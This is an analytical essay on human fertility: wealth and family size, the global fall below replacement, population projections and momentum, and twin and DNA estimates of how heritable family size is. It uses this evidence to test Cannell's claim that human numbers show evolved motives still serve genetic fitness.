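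The American result, from *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, held for white, black and Hispanic women regardless of the age at which they reported their income. However, white women who had more accumulated wealth between about 25 and 35 had more children. The Chilean result comes from *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*. The Japanese results come from *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, which also reports that in most generations men with degrees were more likely than other men to become fathers.

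This difference between the sexes is common. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction*, which covers 23 countries, concludes that income matters more for men's reproduction than for women's. A likely reason is that a high income makes a man more attractive as a partner, whereas a woman often has to give up pay or promotion to have a child.

Education and income can also have different effects. In recent Nordic generations, according to Kolk's review of earlier research, men with more education have more children, but education makes little difference for women. In the Estonian registers, more educated men had more children, while more educated women had fewer. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* notes that among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those with higher measured ability had more children, although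 Vining counted ability among the endowments that reduce fertility. A review of Western societies found that people with higher ability had fewer children.

This evidence does not prove that striving for money gives men more children. Fathers may work harder because they have families to support, and a man's health or temperament could help him both earn more and find a wife. The comparisons also measure what people achieved rather than how much they wanted it. A man who spends his thirties pursuing a promotion he never gets is counted as poor and childless, even though his ambition may be why he has no children. The wish for wealth could therefore be a worse proxy for fitness than wealth itself.

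### The wish for children

Before reliable contraception, sex regularly led to pregnancy, so a separate wish to have children would have added less to fitness than it does now. Without family planning, modern couples could expect around ten children, because few adults die young and mothers breastfeed for less time. Most couples in rich countries have about two or fewer, mainly by choice, so the wish for children now affects family size far more than the strength of sexual desire does.

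Stated wishes for children predict births, but imperfectly. In surveys that follow the same people over time, those who planned to have a child soon are generally much more likely to have had one than those who did not. Still, many planned births never happen. People fail to find a partner, disagree with their partner about having a child, run out of money or discover that they are infertile. Others have children they had not planned.

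Kolk doubts that poorer Swedes want much smaller families than richer ones, and cites research showing that involuntary childlessness is more common among people with low incomes. If Kolk is right, the number of children people want explains little of the difference in family size between rich and poor, and money and partners explain more. The number people want could still explain much of the difference between people with the same income.

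People can also easily satisfy the wish for children with far fewer than would maximize their fitness. In Kolk's data, Swedes with high incomes were more likely than others to have a third or fourth child, but fewer than 1.5% of the population had five or more. In Uppsala, every additional child increased fitness. A parent who feels that two children are enough has fully satisfied the wish but missed most of the possible gain in descendants.

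### Which proxies still work

The wish for children most clearly still brings descendants, followed by men's desire for wealth and status, at least in Sweden. Sexual desire no longer does so reliably, since people can now satisfy it for decades without a pregnancy. In much of the twentieth-century evidence, women who pursued income and education had smaller families, and in some countries they still do, but the reversal of this pattern in Sweden suggests that it depends on how hard it is to combine work with children. The wish to see one's children do well in life is the most likely to now reduce the number of descendants, because parents can satisfy it by having fewer children and giving each a better education.

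We can't detect any of these changes from population growth. Suppose that the richer half of a population has 1.2 surviving children per person, counting each child as half a child for each parent, and the poorer half has 1.6. The population grows by 40% in a generation even though richer people have fewer descendants. If the richer half has 0.9 and the poorer half 0.7, the population shrinks by 20% even though richer people have more descendants. Something similar to the second case happened in Uppsala, where people born between 1915 and 1929 had too few children to replace themselves, but those born into the highest-status families had more children than those born to unskilled workers.

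## Whether falling birth rates cancel the record

Two-thirds of people now live in countries where, as in the Uppsala group, people have too few children to replace themselves (Geruso and Spears 2026, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*). One premise of the argument from human numbers is that human success has lasted through the rise of farming, science and industry. By headcount that is still true, because the population is growing, but forecasters increasingly expect the growth to end within this century.

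The United Nations' latest projections, from 2024, show the population rising from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slipping to 10.2 billion by 2100. They give an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, judge that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman at which a generation just replaces itself. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they expect the population to peak much sooner than the UN does, at about nine billion around 2056.

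### Has the world fallen below replacement?

The usual figure for replacement fertility, 2.1 children per woman, applies to rich countries. Setting the net reproduction rate to 1 gives the general formula:

replacement fertility = 1 / (share of babies who are girls × share of girls who survive to motherhood)

Replacement fertility is 2.07 births per woman if 48.8% of babies are girls and 99% of them survive, and 2.18 if 48.2% are girls and 95% survive. It is higher for the world as a whole than for rich countries because more children die in poor countries and because some parents, in China and Vietnam for example, abort female foetuses. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026), in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?*, put the world figure at 2.18, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it nearer 2.20.

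Eberstadt and Norrick start from a global fertility rate of 2.25 in 2023. The rate was 3.3 in 1990, so it has fallen by about 0.03 a year. At that pace it would be about 2.16 in 2026, just below replacement. In the UN's central projection, the rate falls below replacement two decades from now, which would require the decline to slow to about a quarter of its recent pace.

Recent birth counts suggest that the UN has overestimated births in at least some countries. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. But these countries account for only about an eighth of the world's births, and the shortfall is little more than 1% of the world total. Many poor countries don't register every birth, so nobody can check the UN's projections as precisely there.

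Fernández-Villaverde's own date for when world fertility falls below replacement has also changed. Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) reported an estimate that this had already happened in 2023. The exact year is uncertain, but a few years' difference hardly matters to the argument, because on either forecast the average woman will soon have fewer than one daughter who survives to have children of her own.

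### A decline in almost every country

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. In outline, such a model divides each country's history into a part that it shares with the rest of the world and a part of its own:

fertility in country i in year t = λ<sub>i</sub> F<sub>t</sub> + c<sub>i,t</sub>

F is a single worldwide curve, λ measures how strongly a country follows it, and c is the remainder, which includes the country's own trend. The shared part peaked in 1978, and countries' own trends now drive the decline. Of these trends, 219 are negative, and none is levelling off.

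The decline could still have a common cause. If the same change reached different countries in different decades, it would appear as many separate national trends in a model with only one worldwide curve. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick themselves conjecture that there is a shared cause, which they call modernity. They suggest that in a society of large organisations and formal credentials, a third child is expensive and having no children costs little. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) instead suggests birth control, with delays because it is often harder to get in practice than simple accounts imply.

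Birth rates have fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Colombia's fertility rate is 1.06 and Iran's is 1.44, both below the US rate, according to AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also point out that children come in whole numbers, so small changes in how families are made up can greatly reduce the average. Here is an invented example with 100 women in each population:

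| Number of children | Women in population 1 | Women in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.3 |

In the second population, three-quarters of women still become mothers, and two is still the most common number of children. Yet each generation is less than two-thirds the size of the one before. So a population can shrink quickly even if most people want children and have them.

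### Population momentum

Demographers use the term population momentum for the growth that continues after fertility has fallen, while a large young generation is still having children.

Suppose that everyone has children at 28 and dies at 84. A country has 40 million people in the oldest third of life, 60 million in the middle third and 90 million in the youngest, because each generation has been one and a half times as large as the last. Then fertility suddenly drops. The table gives the total population, in millions, if the net reproduction rate falls to 1 or to 0.8:

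| Years after the drop | Net reproduction rate 1 | Net reproduction rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 190 |
| 28 | 240 | 222 |
| 56 | 270 | 220 |
| 84 | 270 | 176 |
| 112 | 270 | 141 |

If couples have just enough children to replace themselves, the population still grows by 42%. It grows for another generation even if they have only 80% as many.

The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth it expects up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. If the population peaks at nine billion, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast, it will grow by only 0.8 billion more, so low fertility would have to cancel more than 40% of the growth from age structure. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28% of the world's people.

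Momentum can also shrink a population. After 84 years at 0.8, the imaginary country has 72 million old people and only 46 million young ones. If fertility then returned to replacement, the population would still fall by another fifth, to 138 million.

### After 2100

*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) extends the UN's 2022 projections, which end in 2100, by calculating what would happen if fertility settled at various levels. After 2100, each country's fertility changes by 3% every five years until it reaches a chosen long-run rate. The paper also assumes that life expectancy will rise to 100, but this makes little difference to the results because most of the extra years come after people have finished having children.

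If world fertility settles at 1.4 children per woman, the population falls to one billion in 2370. If it settles at 1.2, East Asia's rate at the time of the projection, the population falls below one billion in 2340 and halves again by 2380. That last halving would take about as long as the population took to double in the middle of the twentieth century.

They also modelled a recovery. If fertility first settles at 1.66, the American rate in 2020, each year of delay before it starts to return to replacement makes the final population about 0.7% smaller, and a delay of 30 years makes it 19% smaller. The population settles at about eight billion if the recovery begins in 2125, but if it begins in 2175, the population could settle at two to four billion, depending on how low fertility had been.

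A simpler calculation gives similar timescales. If a population starts at ten billion and has a constant net reproduction rate R and generations of 28 years, then after t years its size is

N = 10 billion × R<sup>t/28</sup>

| Net reproduction rate | Children per woman, if few children die | Years until 1 billion | Years until 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 610 | 1,840 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 290 | 870 |
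| 0.6 | 1.2 | 130 | 380 |

At a rate of 0.8, the population would be back to its size in 1800 within three centuries.

Spears and colleagues stress that their scenarios are conditional, and that nobody can say what people would do once the population was small. But cohort fertility, the number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives, gives them a reason to take lasting low fertility seriously. Among women born since 1950, it has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records, and it has not risen back to 2 in any of them. This measure is more informative than the fertility rate for a single year, which drops when women postpone births and rises when they catch up. Geruso and Spears note that government incentives can greatly change the yearly figures without much effect on how many children women end up having.

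Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick likewise expect only a small rebound as postponed births arrive. They guess that fertility will stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, and that perhaps only very religious societies will reach 1.8. But they write that they "do not know" whether fertility will eventually recover.

Past forecasts support their caution. In 2004 the UN published projections to 2300 in which the population settled at about nine billion. *Dimensions of global population projections* explains that all the UN's long-term scenarios assumed fertility very close to replacement. Assuming fertility will stay at 1.4 for three centuries is just as speculative. No country has had such low fertility for more than a few generations, and national rates can rise. According to Eberstadt and Norrick, Jewish women in Israel had about 2.4 children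 each in 1995 and 3.1 in 2024. Natural selection might also raise birth rates if the tendency to have large families is heritable enough.

### What would count as undoing the record

Whether low fertility would undo human success depends on how one measures success. Cannell measures it by the number of people alive at one time, and puts a typical ape species at fewer than 800,000 animals. At a net reproduction rate of 0.8, the human population would take more than forty generations, or almost 1,200 years, to fall from ten billion to that number, and until then humans would still score higher than a typical ape species.

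A second measure of success is the rate of growth. In a footnote to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell suggests that human success has probably been rising faster than that of any other species ever, and that humans would become the most successful species of all "if current trends continue", but leaves open whether they will. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, so those trends have not continued. By this measure, human success has been declining since then and will become failure when the population begins to shrink.

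Falling birth rates can't reduce the total number of people ever born. Spears and colleagues use an estimate of 120 billion births so far. In their scenarios without a recovery in fertility, the total never exceeds about 150 billion, which would mean that about four-fifths of all the people who will ever live have already been born. The growth of the past two centuries would then have been brief, but it would still count as part of the record.

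This total gives humans a much smaller lead over other apes than Cannell's score does. If an ape species had 800,000 members for 300,000 years, the age of *Homo sapiens*, and annual births equalled 5% of its population, it would have had 12 billion births, a tenth of the human total. Humans would lead by one order of magnitude instead of four, because they were about as rare as other apes for most of their history.

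The best of these measures for judging whether people's motives serve fitness now is growth with the effect of momentum removed, which is roughly the net reproduction rate. Population size takes decades to respond to a change in behaviour, and the total number of births barely responds. The world's net reproduction rate was almost certainly well above 1 throughout the twentieth century and is now close to 1, and it is lower in most countries.

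### What present choices show

If failure means extinction, Cannell's claim that humans have not failed will stay correct for centuries under any of the scenarios above. But by that standard, almost no evidence about how people behave today could count against the claim. For example, if every couple in the world decided tomorrow to have one child, the human score would remain excellent for the rest of their lives.

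A commenter on Cannell's essay drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, arguing that humans abandon evolution's goals as soon as they get the opportunity, because people with the most freedom to choose how many children to have choose to have fewer. That pattern is out of date in some places. Richer Swedes now have more children than poorer ones, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the same within countries generally. But the commenter's conclusion has become more plausible, because the decline in birth rates has spread to poor countries and less educated women.

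There is also good evidence that choice is behind much of the decline. Eberstadt and Norrick report that since the Second World War, the best statistical predictor of a country's fertility has been the number of children its women say they want, which they estimate is about 90% accurate across countries and over time. This makes it hard to blame the decline mainly on infertility, though it doesn't prove that stated wishes cause births, since women may adjust their wishes to what seems possible, and some people want children but can't have them.

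A population can shrink without its members' motives having failed, as the crashes among the Sámi and the blue whales showed. The present decline differs because parents could feed more children than they have. In these conditions, inherited motives lead the average couple in most countries to have fewer than two surviving children.

Falling birth rates don't measure relative fitness, but Cannell's argument relies on absolute numbers. If population growth is evidence that human motives serve fitness, then a voluntary decline when resources are plentiful must be evidence against it.

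### The carrying-capacity explanation

Some defenders of the argument say that human motives still serve genetic fitness, and that population growth is levelling off as it does in any species. When animals arrive in a new habitat, their numbers often rise rapidly and then stabilise at the habitat's carrying capacity, the largest population it can support over the long term. On this view, modern technology has raised the human carrying capacity, and the population is now approaching the new limit.

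The standard equation for this kind of growth is

dN/dt = rN (1 − N/K)

N is the population, K is the carrying capacity and r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. Growth slows as N approaches K and stops when they are equal. In a real population, growth slows and stops because crowding makes food or other necessities scarce, so more animals die or are too poorly nourished to breed as often.

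Human food supplies and survival have improved while global fertility has fallen. Life expectancy reached 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995. Eberstadt and Norrick observe that modern societies have more income, food, housing and health care than before, and more of almost everything else except children. If hunger or disease were holding the population down, food supplies and life expectancy should have fallen too.

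The equation also predicts that a population approaching its limit from below will settle there. In many countries, however, births have fallen far below the level needed to keep the population steady. Italy had 28.3% as many births in 2025 as in 1887, the year with the most births on record. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 within a decade, according to Aris, even though it is one of the richest countries in Asia and its government has committed about $5.5 billion to encouraging marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year. A country at its carrying capacity should have a net reproduction rate of about 1, and Singapore's is less than half that.

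The countries with low fertility also share no obvious shortage. Nepal and Myanmar, which are poor and largely rural, are below replacement, as is Singapore. Chile has a fertility rate of 1.03 and far more land per person than Israel, where fertility has risen. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) finds that fertility declines have begun at widely different income levels, especially in the late twentieth century, and that later transitions have been much faster than earlier ones.

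The St. Louis Fed's *Declining Birth Rates and Global Population Change* (2026) estimates that without the decline in birth rates since 1960, there would be nearly 400 million more people in rich countries and about three billion more in poor ones. This doesn't refute the carrying-capacity explanation, because the estimate assumes the extra people could have survived. Shortages might well have limited a population of more than eleven billion, but birth rates fell before this could be tested in most countries.

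In a more flexible version of the explanation, the scarce resources are homes, childcare and parents' time. These do affect births. High rents, for example, may make young couples wait, although Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think house prices have an ambiguous effect overall because they make owners richer and renters poorer. But most parents who stop at two because of the cost of a bedroom and a university education for each child could keep a third child alive and healthy. Their limit comes from the standard of living they want for their families. So even in this version, people's wishes are keeping their number of descendants down, which the carrying-capacity explanation was meant to rule out.

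### Whether predicting a collapse is circular

In the comments on the original essay, Cannell also objected to critics who appeal to the future, writing that an argument that AI will cause disaster can't rely on predictions of human extinction, because that would be circular. This is right about one line of reasoning. Someone who argues that humans are an evolutionary failure because AI will soon wipe them out, and then uses that failure to show that AI is likely to wipe them out, has assumed the conclusion.

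Demographers forecast population by counting births and deaths, estimating how these will change, and calculating the size of later generations. None of these steps assumes that human motives have stopped serving fitness, or anything about AI, so the forecast is not circular, though it may be wrong, as the UN's was in 2004. The reasoning would be circular only if a critic predicted that fertility will stay low because human drives have failed, and then cited the predicted collapse as proof of that failure.

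A critic can also argue without forecasts. Two-thirds of humanity already live in countries with fertility below replacement. This supports the claim that evolved motives now often lead people to have too few children to replace their own generation, whether or not the population ever collapses.

A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* turned the charge of circularity against Cannell. If AI does threaten humanity, the commenter argued, then humans are doing badly at ensuring their survival, so calling them a success assumes that the threat isn't real. This objection doesn't apply to Cannell's narrower claim, which covers only history to date and would be true even if humans died out next year. It applies better to the premise that human success has lasted, if "lasted" means that it will continue. The number of people alive today can't support that stronger claim, and current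 birth rates are evidence against it.

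## How far the number of children is inherited

How fast natural selection could raise birth rates again depends partly on the heritability of family size. Estimates from twin studies of people born in the twentieth century are about a quarter to a third, and estimates from DNA studies are lower.

### What heritability measures

Written as a formula, heritability is

h² = V<sub>G</sub> / V<sub>P</sub>

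Here V<sub>P</sub> is the trait's total variance, and V<sub>G</sub> is the part due to the summed effects of people's alleles. Suppose the variance in women's number of children is 1.5 and genetic differences account for 0.3 of this. Heritability is then 0.2. This figure describes differences among women, not the share of each woman's children that genes are responsible for. If everyone inherited an equally strong wish for children, the wish might lead to many births but would add nothing to heritability, because it would not make one family larger than another.

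Heritability can change without any change in people's genes. If cheap housing and free childcare halved the environmental part of the variance, from 1.2 to 0.6, heritability would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* describes a real case in which the heritability of young children's IQ was higher where their environments varied less.

The environment can change a trait's average even when the trait is highly heritable. Estonian women, for example, began having children later even though selection favoured starting early.

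### Why theory predicts a low figure

Selection should leave little heritable variation in a trait as closely tied to fitness as the number of children a person has. Alleles that lead to more surviving children spread until everyone has them. The remaining differences between people should then be mostly due to luck and circumstances.

Some researchers have taken Fisher's fundamental theorem to mean that the heritability of fitness must be about zero, and *The Biodemography of Fertility* gives this as one reason they neglected the genetics of family size. *Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior* (2016) calls this a misreading, because Fisher thought fitness was moderately heritable in humans. New mutations also replace some of the variation that selection removes.

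A new environment can raise heritability by giving existing genetic differences new effects. Collins and Page's *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* treats fertility as a combination of traits that includes the wish for children, conscientiousness, the ability to gather resources that attract a partner, and the physical capacity to conceive. If two women in 1800 both married at 25 and had no contraception, each might have five children, even if one longed for babies and the other didn't care for them. With contraception, the first might have three and the second none. Any alleles behind their different wishes already existed, but selection had little chance to remove them while they barely affected family size.

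In 1996 the demographer Richard Udry made a similar prediction about social freedom. He expected inherited inclinations to make little difference where strict norms dictate when people marry and how many children they have, and to matter more where people can choose.

### Parents and children

Fisher made the first well-known estimate in 1930, using records of about 2,000 British aristocrats. The correlation between parents' and children's family sizes was 0.20. A child inherits half of each parent's alleles, so Fisher doubled the correlation to get a heritability of 0.40.

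According to Collins and Page, Fisher also found that a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. If women had simply copied the size of their mothers' families, the grandmother's effect should have been only about 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04. Genetic inheritance predicts that the grandmother's effect would be about half the mother's, as Fisher found. But aristocratic families also hand down land, religion and customs, which can influence several generations, so the pattern doesn't prove that genes were responsible.

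Later studies of relatives produced lower figures. The demographer Michael Murphy reviewed them in 1999 and found an average heritability of about 0.2 in societies that had been through the demographic transition, compared with roughly zero before it. Murphy and a colleague also found that Danes with four or more siblings made up 8.8% of people born in 1968–69 but had 15.1% of that generation's children by the end of 1994. The oldest were only 26 by then, so part of the excess probably came from having children earlier.

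### Twins

Twin studies can separate genes from upbringing better than comparisons of parents and children can. Identical twins share all their alleles, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up in one home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike in their number of children, the simplest explanation is genetic, and one can estimate heritability as

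h² = 2 (r<sub>identical</sub> − r<sub>fraternal</sub>)

where r is the correlation between twins. Among Danes born between 1953 and 1959, the correlations were about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins. The formula gives 0.34, and the fuller statistical model that the researchers used gave about 0.30.

These correlations show no sign that a shared upbringing mattered. If it had, fraternal twins should have been more than half as alike as identical ones. The remaining 70% of the variation came from things twins don't share, such as their partners, or from errors in the data. Heritability was similar, at 0.24, among Swedish twins born between 1915 and 1929.

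The Danish twin register goes back to 1870, so Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen could follow the heritability of the number of children through the demographic transition. In 1999 they reported that it rose among women from close to zero before the transition to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. *Fertility in Advanced Societies* adds that genetic influences largely replaced those of the shared family environment in the younger generations.

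This rise is the best evidence that a new environment made family size more heritable. But *The Biodemography of Fertility* reports that heritability fell close to zero again between the first transition and the second large fall in fertility, which came with the contraceptive pill. Udry's theory can explain the dip because it allows war and economic crisis, as well as strict norms, to suppress genetic influences. However, the theory is hard to refute because it has so many ways to explain low heritability.

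Evidence from the Dutch province of Zeeland supports the theory more directly. Among 100,000 pairs of siblings born between 1810 and 1870, estimated heritability rose during the transition, especially for women in towns or in places with a liberal religious climate. However, comparing ordinary siblings doesn't separate the effects of genes and upbringing as well as comparing twins does.

### Estimates from DNA

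Twin studies assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. This may be false for decisions about having children. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* notes that siblings' behaviour affects a person's chance of becoming a teenage parent. If identical twins are closer than fraternal twins and copy each other more, twin studies will count the effect of this copying as genetic.

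Twins may also be unrepresentative of the general population. None is an only child, and because the tendency to have fraternal twins is partly genetic, fraternal twins may carry more alleles for high fertility. However, *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* found that women in a Swedish twin sample were as likely to be childless as Swedish women in general.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using DNA from unrelated people. Some pairs of strangers are slightly more alike genetically than others. If the more similar pairs also have more similar numbers of children, researchers can estimate heritability from the strength of that pattern, without relying on people who grew up together. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (*Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, 2015) used this method with about a million common genetic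 variants in 4,865 British and Dutch women aged 45 or over. They estimated that the variants explained 10% of the variation in number of children, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from almost zero to 20%.

The estimate is lower than estimates from twins partly because the method misses most rare variants, which can have large effects, and partly because twin and family studies may count some environmental similarity as genetic. The estimate also depends on alleles having the same effects in both countries and in women born decades apart.

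Tropf, Verweij and colleagues tested that last assumption in *Mega-analysis of 31,396 individuals from 6 countries uncovers strong gene-environment interaction*. The version published in 2017 covered 35,062 people from seven populations. Pooling people from different places and generations hid up to 75% of the heritability of number of children, compared with 40% for age at first birth and none for height. If the heritability from common variants were 20% within each population, a pooled study might find only 5%. An allele associated with larger families in one generation may have no effect or the opposite effect in another, and such differences cancel out when researchers average them.

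*Detecting Genotype-Population Interaction Effects by Ancestry Principal Components* cautions that researchers may define and measure traits differently in different countries, which can affect such comparisons. This is a serious problem for education, since countries have different school systems. It seems less likely to explain such a large loss for number of children, which is much easier to count.

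Genome-wide association studies test millions of genetic variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. The 2016 study of 12 loci (places in the genome) analyzed number of children in 343,072 people, but it linked only three of the loci to that trait and the others to age at first birth. A polygenic score built from the results explained 0.2% of the variation in number of children in other samples. This is far below 10% because each variant has a tiny effect that is hard to measure accurately, and the study combined 62 groups of people from different countries and generations.

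*Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) analyzed data from 785,604 people and found 43 loci linked to number of children or childlessness. Many are involved in puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis or menopause. Some variants in the gene *ARHGAP27* were associated with more children but a shorter reproductive lifespan. Trade-offs like this can help keep genetic variation in a population, because neither version of the gene is better in every respect.

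### The ability to conceive and the wish for children

Heritable differences in family size could come from people's bodies or from their choices. Venkatesh, Wittemans and colleagues (2025) studied the physical side in *Genome-wide analyses identify 25 infertility loci and relationships with reproductive traits*, comparing up to 42,629 infertile women and 10,886 infertile men with people without infertility. They define infertility as failure to conceive after a year of regular unprotected sex. They found 22 loci for female infertility and three for male infertility.

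Common genetic variants explained less than 10% of the risk for every type of infertility, from 1.1% for male infertility, which was not clearly different from zero, to 9.5% for infertility caused by a failure to ovulate. These figures describe an underlying risk of infertility, so they can't be compared directly with the heritability of number of children. Two-thirds of the heritable yes-or-no traits in UK Biobank that are about as common have higher estimates.

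One would expect this if selection has long been removing alleles that prevent conception. The individual variants fit the same explanation. A common variant near the gene *WNT4* raises the odds of female infertility by only 10%, while a variant linked to 2.6 times the odds of male infertility makes up fewer than 1% of copies of its gene. The heritability estimates may therefore understate the importance of rare variants.

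*Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* also concludes that the physical ability to conceive plays only a minor role in the inheritance of family size. If this ability were strongly heritable, parents and children should have been most alike in family size when few people used contraception, but researchers have found no inheritance of family size in those times.

There is direct evidence that genes affect the wish for children. Among Danish twins, the reported age at which they first tried to conceive had a heritability of 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men. But only about a tenth of the genetic variation in number of children overlapped with the genetic variation in this age, so when people start trying explains a small part of the inheritance of family size. Studies of how many children Americans want, expect or consider ideal have found heritabilities from 0.24 to 0.76.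 In another American study, genes influenced how many children people had partly through how many they wanted.

If inherited differences in how much people want children caused the rise in the heritability of family size, then the relationship between motives and fitness is different from what it was before the demographic transition.

### Genes and religion

Religious groups show how families can pass on high fertility without passing on alleles for it. In the nineteenth century, women in a rural Catholic community in Poland had about six children each, while women in the Hutterites' communal Protestant colonies had about ten. Henneberg and Rühli attribute the difference to behaviour, since Hutterites tried to have many children and the Polish Catholics used simple methods to limit births.

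Researchers comparing parents with their children could mistake such a difference for genetic inheritance. Suppose a tenth of a generation grows up in a strict sect and averages six children each, while everyone else averages two, and each group's parents had the same average as their children. Within each group, family size varies at random with a variance of 2. The correlation between parents' and children's family sizes is then 0.42, and Fisher's method of doubling it gives a heritability of 84%, even though no alleles are involved. Identical twins would be no more alike in family size than fraternal twins, so a twin study would correctly give a heritability of zero.

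Twin studies can't remove every effect of religion, however. If temperament is partly genetic and affects whether people stay in a religious sect, identical twins will make the same choice more often than fraternal twins. The resulting difference in family size will count as heritable, although it depends on the sect's rules. In a society without such a sect, the same alleles might not affect how many children people have.

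### A reasonable range

The most defensible estimate of the heritability of number of children, within one generation of a rich country, is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lower end comes from DNA studies, which miss rare variants, and the upper end from twin studies, which may count some environmental similarity as genetic. Some generations can fall outside this range, as Danish women did before and during the transition.

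Henneberg and Rühli cite a heritability of about 0.15, well within the range, from a study of birth intervals that controlled for outside influences on fertility. But they say that effective birth control has since reduced heritability to near zero, which conflicts with the figure of about 0.30 for Danes born in the 1950s, most of whom could use the pill. Their claim is more plausible for the part of heritability that comes from the physical capacity to have many children.

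Almost all of these estimates come from people of European ancestry, while most of the world's births are in Asia and Africa. *Genome-Wide Association Study of Parity in Bangladeshi Women*, a rare exception, estimated the heritability of number of children at 0.149, with a standard error of 0.24, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6.

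## Whether selection will raise birth rates again

If 10 to 30 percent of the variation in family size is genetic, natural selection should push birth rates up. Someone who has four children passes on about twice as many copies of their alleles as someone who has two, so any alleles that contribute to large families become more common. Some researchers expect this to reverse the fall in fertility within this century, while others think culture could keep birth rates low for far longer.

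### The breeder's equation

Multiplying the selection differential by the heritability, as for age at first birth, predicts how far a trait's average will change in one generation. Animal breeders write this rule as the breeder's equation:

R = h² S

R is the change in the average, h² the heritability and S the selection differential.

When the trait is number of children, S depends only on how much family sizes differ. Suppose that three women have no children, two children and four children. They have two each on average, but the average child comes from a larger family, because two of the six children grow up in a family of two and the other four in a family of four. The average for children is (2 × 2 + 4 × 4) / 6 = 3.33, so S is 1.33. In general, a family of i children counts i times, and if f is the mean family size and V its variance, the average child comes from a family of

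(V + f²) / f = f + V / f

S is therefore V / f, and the change in fertility per generation is

R = h² V / f

Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if births were spread among women at random. In that distribution the variance equals the mean, so V / f is 1 and the average child comes from a family of f + 1. Fertility then rises each generation by an amount equal to the heritability. They use a heritability of 0.3 and a generation of 30 years, which gives 0.3 more children per woman every generation, or 0.05 every five years.

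That assumption is generous for rich countries, where many couples have exactly two children. Finnish women in the 1970s had a mean of 2.15 children and a standard deviation of 1.11, so V / f was about 0.57 (a little more if the data omit some childless women). The same heritability would add only 0.17 children per generation.

### Collins and Page's forecast

Collins and Page inserted the breeder's equation into the United Nations' own forecasting method. That method lets each country's fertility fall until it has dropped below 2.1, and then assumes that it fluctuates around a long-term mean, μ:

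f<sub>t+1</sub> − μ = ρ (f<sub>t</sub> − μ) + ε

Here f<sub>t</sub> is fertility in one five-year period, ρ sets how slowly it returns to the mean, and ε is random. Collins and Page replaced only this last stage. Their version has no long-term mean, and fertility rises by about 0.05 in each period, apart from random variation.

| | UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
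| European fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | 800 million |
| North American population, 2100 | 500 million | 650 million |

The change is concentrated in Europe and North America because countries there had already completed the transition to low fertility, so selection can raise fertility throughout the century. Most African countries had not, so the forecast for Africa hardly changes. Collins and Page estimate a less than 5% chance that world population will stabilise this century.

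The regional results are close to what you get by adding 0.05 to the fertility rate at each of the 17 five-year steps between 2010–15 and 2095–2100, a total rise of 0.85. Subtracting this from the final figures gives starting rates of about 1.6 for Europe and 1.8 for North America. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that fertility in these countries had reached its lowest point by about 2015 and that nothing else would push it down afterwards.

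### What fertility has done since

World fertility was 2.52 children per woman in 2010–15, where the model begins, and Eberstadt and Norrick put it at 2.25 in 2023. That drop, over about a decade, is almost as large as the net decline the model projects by the end of the century. The UN's latest projection for 2100 is 10.2 billion people, about 1.1 billion below the baseline that Collins and Page started from, and they had raised that baseline by the same amount.

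North American fertility has also fallen, contrary to the model. The model implies a rate of nearly 1.9 by 2020, but the American rate that year was below 1.7. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *On Fertility*, American fertility averaged about 1.9 over the past 50 years and has been below that level since 2011. Selection at Collins and Page's rate should have added half a child per woman over those 50 years.

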